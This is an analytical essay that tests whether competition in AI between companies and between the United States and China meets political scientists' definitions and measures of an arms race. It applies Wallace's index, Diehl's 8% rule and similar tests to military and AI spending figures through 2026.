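# Whether Competition Among AI Developers Is an Arms Race by the Measures of Political Science

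## What political scientists mean by an arms race

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their armed forces quickly and at the same time, each because the other is doing so. The standard examples are Britain and Germany building battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union building nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since the mid-2010s people have also applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), a history partly traced in the defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned in an open letter that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. By 2020 the US Air Force's chief buyer had warned of a "digital arms race with China".

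Political scientists use "arms race" more narrowly than headline writers do, but they have never agreed on a definition. Costlow, Peters and Balzer (2023) complain in *A Misleading Metaphor* that scholars have written whole books about arms races without defining them. Four of the scholars who did try offer definitions or distinctions that are directly relevant to AI.

### Four attempts at a definition

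The earliest of these definitions comes from Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, whose *Arms Races* (1958) described "a progressive, competitive peacetime increase in armaments" by two states or alliances, arising from "conflicting purposes or mutual fears". The increase can be in numbers or in quality, so a navy that replaces sail with steam may be racing just as much as one that doubles its fleet. Each side's programme must depend on the other's. A government that buys weapons to help its industry or reduce unemployment is not racing, and neither is one that thinks it needs a certain force whatever anyone else does. Huntington's example is the US Navy, which grew through the 1880s and 1890s with no apparent reference to any other power. He also dismissed the idea of a "general" arms race among many countries, arguing that either the countries are not reacting to one another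 or the general race is several two-sided quarrels added together. For this reason, researchers in this field usually study pairs of states, called dyads.

Huntington distinguishes relative targets, which a state sets by its rivals' forces, from absolute targets, which it sets by its own needs. Britain sized its fleet of capital ships (the largest warships) against rival fleets, but it sized its cruiser force by the needs of a scattered empire. Only relative targets can drive an arms race. If every state had absolute targets, each would build without regard to what the others built. Huntington also warns that governments sometimes announce an absolute target to hide a relative one, which still applies to official strategy documents.

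The strategist Colin Gray put more weight on speed than Huntington, who set no minimum pace. Mark Rolls quotes Gray's 1971 definition in *Arms Acquisitions, Defence Spending and the Security Dilemma in East Asia* (2015), a paper from New Zealand's Centre for Strategic Studies. Gray required at least two parties who see themselves as adversaries, who increase or improve their weapons "at a rapid rate", and who shape their forces with "general attention" to each other's past, present and expected behaviour. The Diplomat (2016) lists Gray's four conditions, one of which is that each side plans its forces for their likely effect in fighting or deterring the other. Gray's definition excludes slow build-ups that Huntington's includes. It is looser about causes, because a government can pay general attention to a rival without changing its own purchases in response. Rolls applied the definition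 to East Asia when real defence spending across Asia was growing by 2% to 5% a year, and concluded that "race" was hard to defend.

Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which Scharre quotes and applies to AI, is the strictest. It requires "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. The nations must also have closely interdependent foreign and defence policies and "roughly comparable" capabilities. The definition therefore excludes ordinary re-equipment and a great power arming against a small neighbour. It also excludes a case that Huntington would count, in which two states transform the quality of their weapons while their budgets stay flat. This is a problem when applying the definition to AI, since new software may change what a force can do without much changing what it costs.

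Charles Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, mainly distinguishes between kinds of arms race rather than defining the category. He asks whether a build-up is the best policy available to a state, given the dangers it faces. If it is, arming is rational, even if war follows. If the build-up fits the state's situation badly, Glaser calls it suboptimal, and he argues that such races make war unnecessarily likely. He includes build-ups driven by domestic pressure, which Wallace excludes, and treats that pressure as one reason states arm suboptimally. His scheme therefore excludes the fewest cases of the four, and it is more useful for evaluating an arms race than for deciding whether something is one.

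Gray later came to doubt the concept itself. In *Understanding the Arms Race* (1982), he observed that Washington and Moscow had each named the other as its principal adversary, followed the other's weapons programmes almost desperately, and watched its own place in the military balance. He wrote that these three facts did not add up to an arms race, and suggested that the concept might be "mainly metaphor". A few pages later, he nevertheless insisted that there was an arms race, with the Americans jogging and the Soviets running. Costlow and colleagues report that he eventually concluded, after 25 years of research by others, that the term cannot be "defined usefully".

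That seems too strong. The definitions differ on pace and cause, but they share enough parts that one can check a case against each part.

### Six criteria

| Criterion | What has to be true | Main basis | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified rivals | Each party regards the other as a particular adversary | Huntington; Gray's 1971 definition | A "general" build-up with no particular opponent |
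| Arms as the thing accumulated | The parties add military force, in number or in quality | All four | Competition for wealth, territory or markets |
| Abnormal and simultaneous growth | Both sides arm faster than usual, in the same years | Wallace; Gray's 1971 definition | Routine modernisation; a one-sided build-up |
| Action-reaction | Each side arms because the other does | Huntington; Wallace | Coincidental arming; arming for domestic reasons |
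| Mutual threat perception | Each side sees the other's forces as a danger to itself | Huntington; Gray's 1971 definition | Fear on one side only; friendly competition |
| Roughly comparable strength | Neither side is hopelessly outmatched | Wallace | A great power against a minor one |

A case that meets all six is an arms race in the full sense: a rapid, simultaneous military build-up by rivals, each arming because the other does. Two states that arm fast in the same years are in a mutual build-up, whether or not either is responding to the other. If each arms for reasons unconnected with the other, the mutual build-up is coincidental arming. Budget figures alone cannot distinguish coincidental arming from a race, because both states' spending rises in either case. The difference is that a race involves action-reaction, which SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute,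 describes as a loop in which one state fears another and arms, the rival sees this and arms too, and the rival's response gives the first state a reason to arm again.

Some of the criteria overlap but are distinct. A state can take account of a neighbour's weapons without the two being enemies. A 2010 commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, accepted that China's purchases might be shaping what Japan and India bought, but called it an over-stretch to say that either country had a relationship of mutually acknowledged hostility with China. Threat perception depends on what each side believes, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Huntington notes that in 1914 the Germans believed the French army had 121,000 more men than their own, while the French believed the German army had 134,000 more than theirs. At least one estimate must have been wrong, but each gave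 the side that held it a reason to arm.

The criterion that competitors accumulate arms is difficult to apply when they accumulate something they could turn into arms. Huntington writes that governments in the seventeenth century competed to pile up money, which they could later turn into soldiers and ships, and he calls this in some respects the equivalent of a modern arms race. In his account, the race for arms replaced the earlier races for treasure and then territory only when standing forces became the direct measure of a state's power. Spending on AI raises the same difficulty, because AI has uses across the whole economy and it is unclear what exactly the competitors are accumulating.

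### The security dilemma

Two states can enter an arms race even if neither is an aggressor. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described the security dilemma, in which many of the steps that make one state safer make other states less safe. Liff and Ikenberry (2014) apply this idea to the United States and China in *Racing toward Tragedy?* China builds up its forces, in large part to offset American military superiority. The United States responds by strengthening its alliances and its presence in the Pacific, which it regards as defensive. China sees this as an attempt to contain it and spends more. Both governments may want only to keep what they have, but neither can prove this to the other.

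According to Jervis, the security dilemma is worst when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones and attacking has the advantage over defending. The dilemma is one cause of arms races but is distinct from them. Liff and Ikenberry found some competition driven by the dilemma in the Asia-Pacific, but they also found build-ups caused by plain conflicts of interest, where one side believed that the other wanted to change the status quo. Huntington's phrase covers both, the dilemma under "mutual fears" and the real disputes under "conflicting purposes". States can also face the dilemma without being in an arms race. Scharre thought this was true of military AI in 2021, and that "security dilemma" described the competition much better than "arms race" because there was fear and rivalry without the spending.

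### Modernisation and one-sided build-ups

All armed forces replace worn-out equipment, usually with something better. Wallace considered this normal, even when a state had a particular opponent in mind. Replacement can be slow, as it is in the American nuclear programme. Costlow and colleagues calculate that the US Navy will have spent 25 years developing and building Columbia-class submarines by the time the last one planned enters service in the 2040s. The CSS paper adopts a spectrum from the scholars Barry Buzan and Eric Herring that runs from maintaining the military status quo, through "arms competition", to arms racing. Buzan and Herring thought it more informative to ask which way a case was moving than which side of a strict dividing line it fell on. This is sensible advice for a region observed over many years, but it still requires some account of what counts as arms racing.

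A one-sided build-up is easy to mistake for an arms race when the side that is arming believes it has a competitor. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) gives two American cases. In the late 1950s, experts in Washington were sure that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles, and they pressed for a crash programme to close the "missile gap". A 1961 US intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty. During the Second World War, many scientists worked on the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would build it first, but Hitler had decided in June 1942 against an all-out effort. In both cases the United States was reacting to rival programmes that were much smaller than Americans believed.

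The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists piece suggests that this mistake is more likely with AI than with missiles, because software is harder to verify and progress in it is relatively easy to fake. Officials can request the same budget in response to an imagined lead as they would to a real one.

### Three levels of competition in AI

People who speak of an AI arms race may mean any of three contests. Companies compete to build the most capable models and to win customers. The United States and China compete for the economic and political advantages of leading in the technology. Their armed forces, along with those of other states, compete to put AI to military use.

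These contests affect one another, since companies sell to governments and governments decide which chips companies may buy. Each still has to be judged separately, because one may meet the criteria for an arms race when another does not. Two firms can watch each other closely and spend heavily without fearing attack, for example, while two armies that fear each other a good deal might spend rather little on AI. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes the making of AI tools as largely a business competition among dozens of private actors. They pursue profit, and the best measures of their success are revenue and market share.

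Military history has precedents for such mixed results. Huntington describes how Germany's land race with France slackened in the mid-1890s, after which Germany turned to a naval race with Britain. For the first decade of the twentieth century, the cost of the fleet kept the army from growing substantially. An observer in 1905 would therefore have found an arms race by looking at Germany's navy, but not by looking at its army. Gray thought that Soviet defence spending during the Cold War followed the overall level of the American effort, and that Soviet forces adapted to the details of particular American weapons. He saw little reaction at the level in between, that of major weapons programmes. Scholars who ignored the differences between these levels could plausibly argue either that the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States or that it was not.

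### Whether the competitors are comparable in strength

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, all from American companies. Amazon and Meta also build models. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Chinese companies produce the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are some months behind the leading American ones.

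Wallace gives no ratio for "roughly comparable," but a historical case gives some idea of how unequal the two sides in a race can be. By Huntington's account, the French navy was about two-thirds as strong as the British from the middle of the eighteenth century to the 1840s. France then challenged that ratio, and the naval race that followed is the first on his list of thirteen. So the weaker side needs enough strength to put the existing balance in doubt, but it does not need parity.

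The United States and China qualify by that standard. Scharre thought in 2021 that they arguably did, and a lag of months in model quality is well within the range. The case against rests on the resources behind the models. According to CEPA, the American private sector has twice as many AI researchers as China's, almost three times the investment and a dominant position in semiconductors. The chips matter most, because China's standing depends partly on supplies that Washington can restrict. Lewis doubts that Washington could shut China out altogether, since a competitor can make up for weaker chips by combining more of them or using software to work around the shortfall. The two countries are therefore comparable now, but China's position is less secure.

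Among companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google plainly meet the criterion. The best Chinese developers meet it more loosely because they are some months behind. These comparisons all use released models. The leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gaps among them, and between them and their Chinese rivals, may be larger than they appear.

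## How an arms race is measured

Of the six criteria, abnormal and simultaneous growth is the easiest to quantify, because governments publish budgets and count their soldiers. Political scientists mostly take both figures from successive editions of *National Material Capabilities*, a dataset from the Correlates of War Project, a long-running academic effort to collect data on wars and their causes. Version 7.0 covers 1816 to 2022. The main measures of arms races all use such figures, but they can give different results for the same pair of states.

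### Multiplying the growth rates

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, asked whether serious disputes between major powers were more likely to become wars when an arms race had come first. He needed a score for each pair of disputants. He began by fitting a curve to each state's arms spending over time, which smooths out one-year jumps such as the bill for a large ship. From the curve he read off how fast spending was growing before the dispute, and then he multiplied the two states' rates:

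index = growth rate of state A × growth rate of state B

If both states expand their arms by 10% a year, the index is 100. If one state doesn't expand its arms, the index is zero, however fast the other does. Wallace therefore expected high values only where both states had armed rapidly at the same time.

Multiplying two states' growth rates does not quite ensure that a high score means both are arming fast. A pair growing at 30% and 4% scores 120, higher than the 100 for a pair growing at 10% each, although 4% may be an ordinary year for the slower state. Multiplication favors balance when total growth is fixed (17 times 17 is 289, while 30 times 4 is 120), but real pairs have no fixed total, so one state's very fast growth can make up for the other's slow growth. The product is also positive when both states are cutting their forces (−5 times −6 is 30), so anyone using it has to remove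 those pairs first.

### The 8% rule

Wallace reported a very strong link between arms races and war, and other researchers soon tried to reproduce it. In *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look*, Diehl (1983) criticised Wallace's index and how he had coded his cases. Diehl adjusted both, repeated the test on disputes among major powers from 1816 to 1970, and found almost no link.

Diehl looked for what he called a "mutual military buildup", in which each state has to qualify on its own. In the version later researchers use, each state must increase its military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years. One state can qualify by spending and the other by recruiting.

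Suppose state A spends 100, 109, 119 and 131 in four successive years, while state B spends 60, 65, 71 and 77. A's spending grows by 9.0%, 9.2% and 10.1%, and B's by 8.3%, 9.2% and 8.5%. Each state has three consecutive increases above 8%, so the pair passes the test. B's budget is about 60% of A's, but the result doesn't depend on the budgets' relative size or on whether either general staff knew of the other's plans.

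| Average yearly growth of A and B | Product of the two rates | 8% rule, if growth is steady for three years |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4% and 8.7% (the example above) | 82 | Passes |
| 10% and 10% | 100 | Passes |
| 30% and 4% | 120 | Fails |
| 20% and 7.9% | 158 | Fails |

The two methods rank these pairs in opposite ways. The 8% rule is better at excluding one-sided build-ups, but the last row shows the drawback of a fixed threshold. A state whose military spending grows by 7.9% a year is arming about as fast as one at 8%, and neither Huntington's nor Wallace's definition gives a reason to choose 8% over 7% or 9%. The threshold is still fairly demanding, since three years of 8% growth amount to a 26% increase. With inflation at 5%, a budget that grows by 8% in cash buys less than 3% more, so the rule means little unless researchers correct for inflation.

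### Comparing a state with its own past

In a 1987 doctoral dissertation at the University of Rochester, Michael Horn compared each state with its own record instead of applying one threshold to all states. To count as racing, a state had to increase its military spending faster, on average, in the years before a dispute than over the whole period from 1816 to 1980. Spending also had to grow faster in the second half of the years before the dispute than in the first half. Horn took the idea of acceleration from Lewis Fry Richardson, who pioneered the mathematical study of arms races and distinguished races that stabilize from those that escalate out of control.

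Horn's measure fits the word "abnormal" in Wallace's definition better than a flat 8% does. Two states whose spending usually grows by 1% a year, and whose growth then rises from 3% to 5%, pass Horn's test but fail the 8% rule. Horn's test also requires growth to accelerate, which is odd, because two rivals that each raise spending by a steady 10% a year for twelve years would fail it. Horn tried run-ups of six and twelve years and concluded that arms races were considerably rarer than his predecessors had thought.

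Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) used both Diehl's measure and Horn's and found a positive link between arming and war with each. The choice of measure may therefore not matter much for an average over hundreds of disputes, but it matters a good deal more when classifying a single pair of countries, such as the United States and China.

### Adding rivalry and historical evidence

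Wallace, Diehl and Horn all looked at arming in the years before a dispute, so a pair of states that armed for a decade without reaching a dispute did not enter their data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, pointed out that such data could not show whether arming deters disputes, because deterrence had already failed in every case. They searched for arms races first, whether or not a dispute followed.

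They also changed the criteria, searching only among strategic rivals (pairs of states whose leaders saw each other as enemies) between 1816 and 1993 and requiring the arming to be interdependent. The political scientist Steven Miller sets out the procedure in his codebook for *mmb_war*, a dataset that largely follows theirs. The pair must be in a rivalry, and both states must meet the 8% rule for three years. Historical evidence must then support the view that each state directed its build-up at the other, rather than arming at the same time by coincidence or because of other priorities.

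Unlike the earlier steps, which use figures to produce a list of candidates, the last step requires someone to read the history. Miller calls the remaining cases "mutual military build-ups", but by the terms used here they are arms races, because the historical check is meant to remove coincidental arming. The original list, reproduced as *grh_arms_races*, contains 71 races.

Miller's revisions show how much judgement goes into such a list. He dropped the race between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 because the two countries were already at war and mobilising for it. He dropped the 1970s race between Ethiopia and Somalia because, although Ethiopia was clearly arming, the newer data showed only one year of rapid growth for Somalia, 1974. He extended the early-1970s race between Spain and Morocco by a year because Spain was still building up in 1975, and he often did the same where one side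 had started a year before the other. This is sensible, since a state reacting to a rival will usually start later. Requiring both sides to grow in exactly the same years would tend to exclude the cases researchers want to find.

### False positives under the 8% rule

Without the rivalry requirement and the historical check, the 8% rule would count any two states that happened to arm in the same years. For example, the United Kingdom and Benin, a small West African country, would qualify if both expanded their armies by 8% a year for three years, although they are not military competitors.

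Such cases could easily accumulate. An army of 2,000 soldiers needs only 160 recruits to grow by 8%, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of states. If ten states arm rapidly in the same three years, each for its own domestic reasons, they form 45 pairs, all of which pass the test even though none is an arms race. Checking the budgets more carefully would not help, because the budgets really did grow, so coincidental arming is a bigger hazard for these measures than bad data.

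Shared causes make it more likely that rivals' military spending will rise together by coincidence. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who studied Greece and its rivals the Ottoman Empire and Turkey from 1828 onwards, think this is especially likely when states have several opponents, or when a large war or a change in military technology pushes up spending everywhere. The United States and China now meet both conditions, since each plans against more than one possible opponent and AI is a change in technology that many armed forces are trying to absorb at once.

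Greece and Turkey are a clear case of coincidental arming. From 1930 to 1956 the two countries were at peace and had no militarized disputes, yet in some of those years both built up their forces at the same time. Nioutsikos and colleagues attribute this to the wider European crisis before the Second World War and then the early Cold War.

Restricting the search to rivals would remove this case, along with any pair like Britain and Benin, but rivals can also build up at the same time by coincidence. By one standard coding, Greece and the Ottoman Empire (later Turkey) were strategic rivals from 1827 to 1930. We cannot tell from that coding which build-ups during the century were responses to the other side. Nioutsikos and colleagues conclude that statistics can only locate mutual build-ups, and that establishing the motive takes historical research on each one.

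They propose a different threshold for the statistical part. They argue that states in a severe rivalry get used to high military spending, so what counts as unusual should depend on how severe the rivalry is at the time. They divide a pair's history into periods of stronger and weaker rivalry and calculate each state's average growth in military spending in each period. A three-year block is a mutual build-up if, in most of its years, both states' spending grew faster than their own averages. Greece and the Ottoman Empire fought three wars between 1866 and 1924, and this method finds one build-up between them in those years, from 1910 to 1913. When they count any sustained growth, they get three clusters.

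Their threshold also has a weakness, because a state cannot always be above its own average. If two rivals arm rapidly throughout a period, their averages will be high and many of their years will look normal.

Spending measures can also miss races. After the Greek navy defeated the Ottoman navy in the First Balkan War, the Ottoman government set out to acquire two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the time, and Greece responded with orders of its own. This is one of the clearest historical cases of action and reaction, yet Nioutsikos and colleagues note that some earlier researchers had found no mutual build-up in the two countries' entire history.

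The ships also show who the opponent was, unlike a budget total. Greece was also a rival of Bulgaria, but Greek capital ships were strategically useful only against the Ottomans. Much of AI doesn't indicate an opponent in this way, because a government can use the same model to plan against any opponent or to process tax returns.

### Newer data on spending and weapons

All of these measures depend on knowing what states spent, which is often uncertain because records are missing, sources disagree, and currencies and accounting methods change. To deal with this, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) built the Global Military Spending Dataset, presented in *Measuring Arms*. It merges 76 existing spending variables, according to *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* (2026), a summary from ICPSR, an American social science data archive. A statistical model treats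 each source as an imperfect measurement of true spending, which can't be observed directly. Our World in Data explains that the model produces a best estimate and a range of plausible values for each country in each year from 1816 to 2023.

The range matters because growth rates magnify error. Suppose a state's true spending rises from 100 to 103, and each year's figure could be wrong by 5% in either direction. The recorded growth could then range from −7% to almost 14%, so the state might pass the 8% rule or appear to be disarming. If the same error recurs every year, it cancels out, so a source that always leaves out the same item can still give good growth rates. With the new dataset, a researcher could draw many possible values from each range, apply the 8% rule to every draw, and report how often the pair passes, which would reflect the uncertainty better than a yes or no. The dataset's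 estimates of total spending tend to be somewhat higher than SIPRI's headline figures, so switching from SIPRI to the dataset halfway through a series would create growth that never happened.

Better figures do not reduce coincidental arming, and one finding from the new dataset suggests the problem is more serious. Barnum and colleagues report that military spending now tracks economic surplus more closely than at any time in the last two hundred years. Two countries whose economies boom at the same time will therefore tend to arm at the same time, whatever they think of each other.

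Another approach is to count weapons instead of money. *Planes, Trains, and Armored Mobiles* (Gannon 2023) introduced a dataset of the weapons that states owned between 1970 and 2014. *A new data set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) goes back much further by recording something simpler, the year in which each country started using each of 29 technologies, from the flintlock musket to the armed drone. The published version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies, including ballistic missiles.

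A country's overall score is the number of technologies on the list that it uses or has already replaced with something better. Researchers can also calculate how far it lagged behind the leader. France adopted recoilless artillery in 1898 and Germany in 1904, a lag of six years. These measures can show the races in quality that Wallace's definition leaves out. Countries also adopted a technology about three years sooner when a neighbour had taken it up early, which is slight evidence that they were reacting to each other.

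The data don't record quantity, so a country with ten armed drones gets the same entry as one with ten thousand. Hariri and Wingender defend this by arguing that armies standardise their equipment, so adoption is soon complete. Russia, for example, adopted a new rifle in 1891 and had made two million of them within five years. The argument works for rifles but is less convincing for software, which one office of a defence ministry can use for years while the rest of the ministry does not.

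### What a measure for AI would have to count

Total defence spending is too coarse to reveal an arms race in AI. If a state devotes 1% of its defence budget to AI and then doubles that amount, the total rises by only 1%, which would have little effect on Wallace's index or on whether the state meets the 8% rule. The AI budget alone is too sensitive, because programmes that start from almost nothing can double in a year, and nearly every pair of countries with new AI programmes would count as being in an arms race. A usable measure must combine the growth of military AI spending with its share of the defence budget, so that doubling a trivial amount is not mistaken for a crash programme.

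Personnel figures are misleading here. Hariri and Wingender found in earlier work that, at a given level of spending, states with more advanced arms had fewer soldiers. A state that replaced crews with autonomous systems could be arming quickly while its headcount fell.

A measure of an arms race would also have to compare spending with the equipment that armed forces field. Hariri and Wingender count only equipment designed to kill, and they leave out radar, military organisation and doctrine. By that standard, a model that sorts satellite images is not an arm. But they treat a machine gun mounted on a helicopter as a new technology, distinct from both the gun and the helicopter. By the same reasoning, a drone that selects its own targets would be distinct from one that a pilot steers. An AI version of their list could record each such combination, the year each force adopted it and roughly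 how many the force has. It would need a separate entry for intelligence analysis, planning and logistics, where much of the military value of AI may lie.

The measure would also need a baseline, and Horn's approach is more useful for this than a flat 8%. The relevant baseline is how fast armed forces in general are adopting AI, including those with no particular rival. If most of them are expanding their programmes at a similar rate, simultaneous growth in the United States and China is weak evidence of a race between them. Stronger evidence would come from the step that Gibler and colleagues added, finding dated decisions, budget justifications or changes of plan that refer to the other side's programme.

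Another limitation is that the spending and adoption datasets stop in 2022 or 2023, before much of the current growth in AI. A build-up that began in 2024 could not satisfy a three-year rule until the figures for 2026 were available, and even those figures may leave out secret programmes.

The standard measures cannot be applied directly to companies, because companies have no military budgets. The nearest substitute is capital expenditure, their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Even if that spending counts as arming, measuring it raises a familiar problem. When demand is rising across an industry, almost any two firms will pass an 8% rule together, including pairs that barely compete.

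## Military spending on AI in the United States and China

Researchers can apply the growth test directly to military budgets. Paul Scharre did so in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race. He accepted that the United States and China arguably met Wallace's other conditions, but thought that AI spending fell short. He cited an estimate by Bloomberg Government, a news and research service, that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020. The whole defence budget was over $700 billion, so AI's share was roughly 0.7%. Scharre compared this spending with Wallace's benchmark, which put the historical average growth of military spending at 4% to 5% a year after inflation and associated arms races with growth above 10%, sometimes as high as 20% to 25%.

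### Share and growth

The 0.7% figure is AI's share of the Pentagon's budget in 2020, whereas Wallace's benchmark is the growth rate of a state's total military spending. AI's share could have been 0.7% whether the Pentagon's AI budget had doubled or halved since 2019, and whether its total budget was growing by 2% or 20%.

Scharre's argument does hold in a narrower form. If the rest of the budget had stayed flat, AI spending would have had to grow about fifteenfold in one year to raise the total by 10%. AI spending therefore could not have produced an arms race in Wallace's sense in 2020. But the two countries could have been in a general arms race in which AI was a small part of the spending. They could also have been racing in one kind of weapon while the rest of their budgets stayed flat, much as Germany built up its navy after 1900 at the expense of its army.

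The 0.7% figure doesn't let Scharre rule out a general race, because that depends on how fast the total budget grew. Pentagon figures reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine show the budget rising from $688 billion in fiscal 2019 to $723 billion in 2020, including supplementals (money that Congress adds during the year). That is 5% before inflation, close to Wallace's historical average. By Wallace's criterion, then, Scharre was right that there was no general race in 2020.

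The table updates this by applying the three-year 8% rule separately to total military spending and to military spending on AI and autonomy.

| What is growing | United States | China | Do both pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total military spending after inflation, in 2023, 2024 and 2025 | 2.3%, 5.7%, −7.5% | 6.0%, 7.0%, 7.4% | No |
| AI and autonomy spending after inflation | Very roughly 7% a year from 2020 to 2025 (plausible range 2% to 11%) | No usable figures | Unknown |

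### Total military spending

The totals come from SIPRI, which corrects for inflation. SIPRI (2026) gives the growth rates for 2025. Breaking Defense's *Global military spending hits ‘all-time high’ of $2.4 trillion* (2024) reported those for 2023, and The News, a Pakistani newspaper, reported those for 2024. SIPRI revises its whole database every year, so the older rates may have changed slightly. SIPRI (2025) put the growth of world military spending in 2024 at 9.4%, then raised it to 9.7% a year later. Revisions of that size wouldn't change the result, because American spending fell in 2025 and China's 7.4% rise that year was its largest in a decade, so China did not have even one year of 8% growth in that period, let alone three in a row.

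Wallace's index gives the same answer. Between 2016 and 2025 American spending rose by 11% and Chinese spending by 62%, or about 1.2% and 5.5% a year. The product is about 6, compared with 100 for two states growing at 10% each. (This is only an approximation, since it skips Wallace's curve-fitting.)

The United States and China do meet a looser threshold from Nioutsikos and colleagues, who would compare each country's spending growth with its own average. If the averages cover the last decade, both countries exceeded theirs in 2023 and 2024, which is enough for 2023 to 2025 to count as a mutual build-up. China exceeded its average by only half a percentage point in 2023.

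Even so, this looks more like coincidental arming than an arms race. SIPRI counts military aid as the donor's spending, and from 2022 to 2025 Congress allocated $127 billion to the Pentagon for support to Ukraine. SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026) attributes the American fall in 2025 mainly to the lack of new military aid for Ukraine. Much of the change in the American figures therefore came from helping Ukraine fight Russia. The United States was still increasing its investment in nuclear and conventional weapons in 2025, partly to deter China, so the fall does not mean that it had become less concerned about China.

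Military spending has not taken a growing share of either economy. Scharre describes arms races as spirals in which rivals devote ever-greater shares of their national wealth to defence. China spent 1.7% of its GDP on its military in both 2016 and 2025, while the American share fell from 3.4% to 3.1%. Chinese military spending has grown about as fast as the Chinese economy, which fits Barnum and colleagues' finding that military spending now tracks economic surplus unusually closely. The growth in China's military spending is also not unusual by current standards. Outside the United States, world military spending rose by 9.2% in 2025, with rises of 8.9% in India, 9.7% in Japan and 14% in Taiwan.

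The Pentagon's budget rose from $862 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009 billion in 2026, an increase of 17% before inflation, and the administration has requested $1,450 billion for 2027, another 44%. The 2026 increase is smaller than it looks because nearly all of it comes from a package that Congress passed in July 2025, and the Pentagon has until 2029 to commit that money. The package included about $157 billion for defence, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Some of the newer requests also have little to do with China. In June 2026 the White House asked for a further $67 billion for the Pentagon, mostly for what it called urgent needs related to the war with Iran.

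Even if American spending surges, the pair cannot meet the 8% rule soon. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, and the draft budget for 2026 set growth at 7%, according to RTHK's *China's defence budget growth slows to 7pc* (2026). If SIPRI's estimate of China's growth in 2026 is close to that rate, the earliest three-year period in which China could meet the rule is 2027 to 2029.

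### American requests for AI and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's requests for AI and autonomy have grown much faster than its total budget. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for defences against drones, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). For fiscal 2027 it requested $102.5 billion under the heading "next-generation technology and autonomy". The Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) breaks down this sum in its *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

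| Line in the fiscal 2027 request | $ billion | What the money would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 46.0 | Data centres and portable computing for the armed forces |
| Drone purchases | 16.9 | Uncrewed systems for air, land, surface and undersea use |
| Counter-drone defences | 14.4 | Interceptors and other protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics | 13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of container platforms |
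| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | Software that lets autonomous systems operate together |
| Force generation | 4.3 | Training, exercises and personnel |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Classified |
| "Pace-setting" projects | 0.5 | AI for intelligence reports, cyber operations and maintenance |

How much of this is military AI depends on what one counts. The software and AI projects alone come to $7.4 billion, or 0.5% of the $1,450 billion requested. Adding the data centres brings the total to $53.4 billion, or 3.7%, and the whole heading is about 7%. The narrowest count is below the 0.7% that Scharre used in 2021, and the widest is about ten times that figure. All three counts leave out any AI the Pentagon buys under other headings of its budget.

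Congress had not enacted any of this funding by the start of September 2026. The administration put all of it in a $350 billion request that depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. CSIS reported in August that the House had passed a budget resolution with room for only $60 billion of defence money, and that the Senate had postponed a vote on a version with the same amount. Senator Mitch McConnell said it was "safe to conclude" there would be no such bill, according to Defense Daily. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reports that a stopgap law holds the Pentagon at its 2026 spending levels until 11 December. The Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or increase production under such a law.

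The gap between request and appropriation is widest at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon office that tests and integrates drones. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion for it in 2027. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $1 billion. That is about what remains of the request after subtracting the $53.6 billion in reconciliation money for drones, so the committee may have funded only the part in the Pentagon's ordinary budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the Senate's bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the office and $6.2 billion in all for drones and defences against them. The $6.2 billion is about 0.6% of the bill's $1.1 trillion total.

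### Small bases and new labels

The request for DAWG is an increase of more than 24,000%. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes it as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The percentage is large mainly because the office's budget was tiny. If DAWG had started with $10 billion, the same increase in dollars would have been about 540%. Even the House committee's $1 billion would be a rise of more than 340%, so an office can pass any growth threshold that political scientists have proposed while accounting for a tenth of one per cent of the defence budget.

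A comparison that covers all drone spending gives a much smaller figure. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, puts the 2027 request for drones and counter-drone technology at more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level. That implies about $25 billion in 2026, but the Pentagon's requests for autonomous systems and counter-drone work that year total $16.5 billion, presumably because the two baselines cover different programmes. Measured against the lower baseline, the 2027 request would be about four and a half times the 2026 level.

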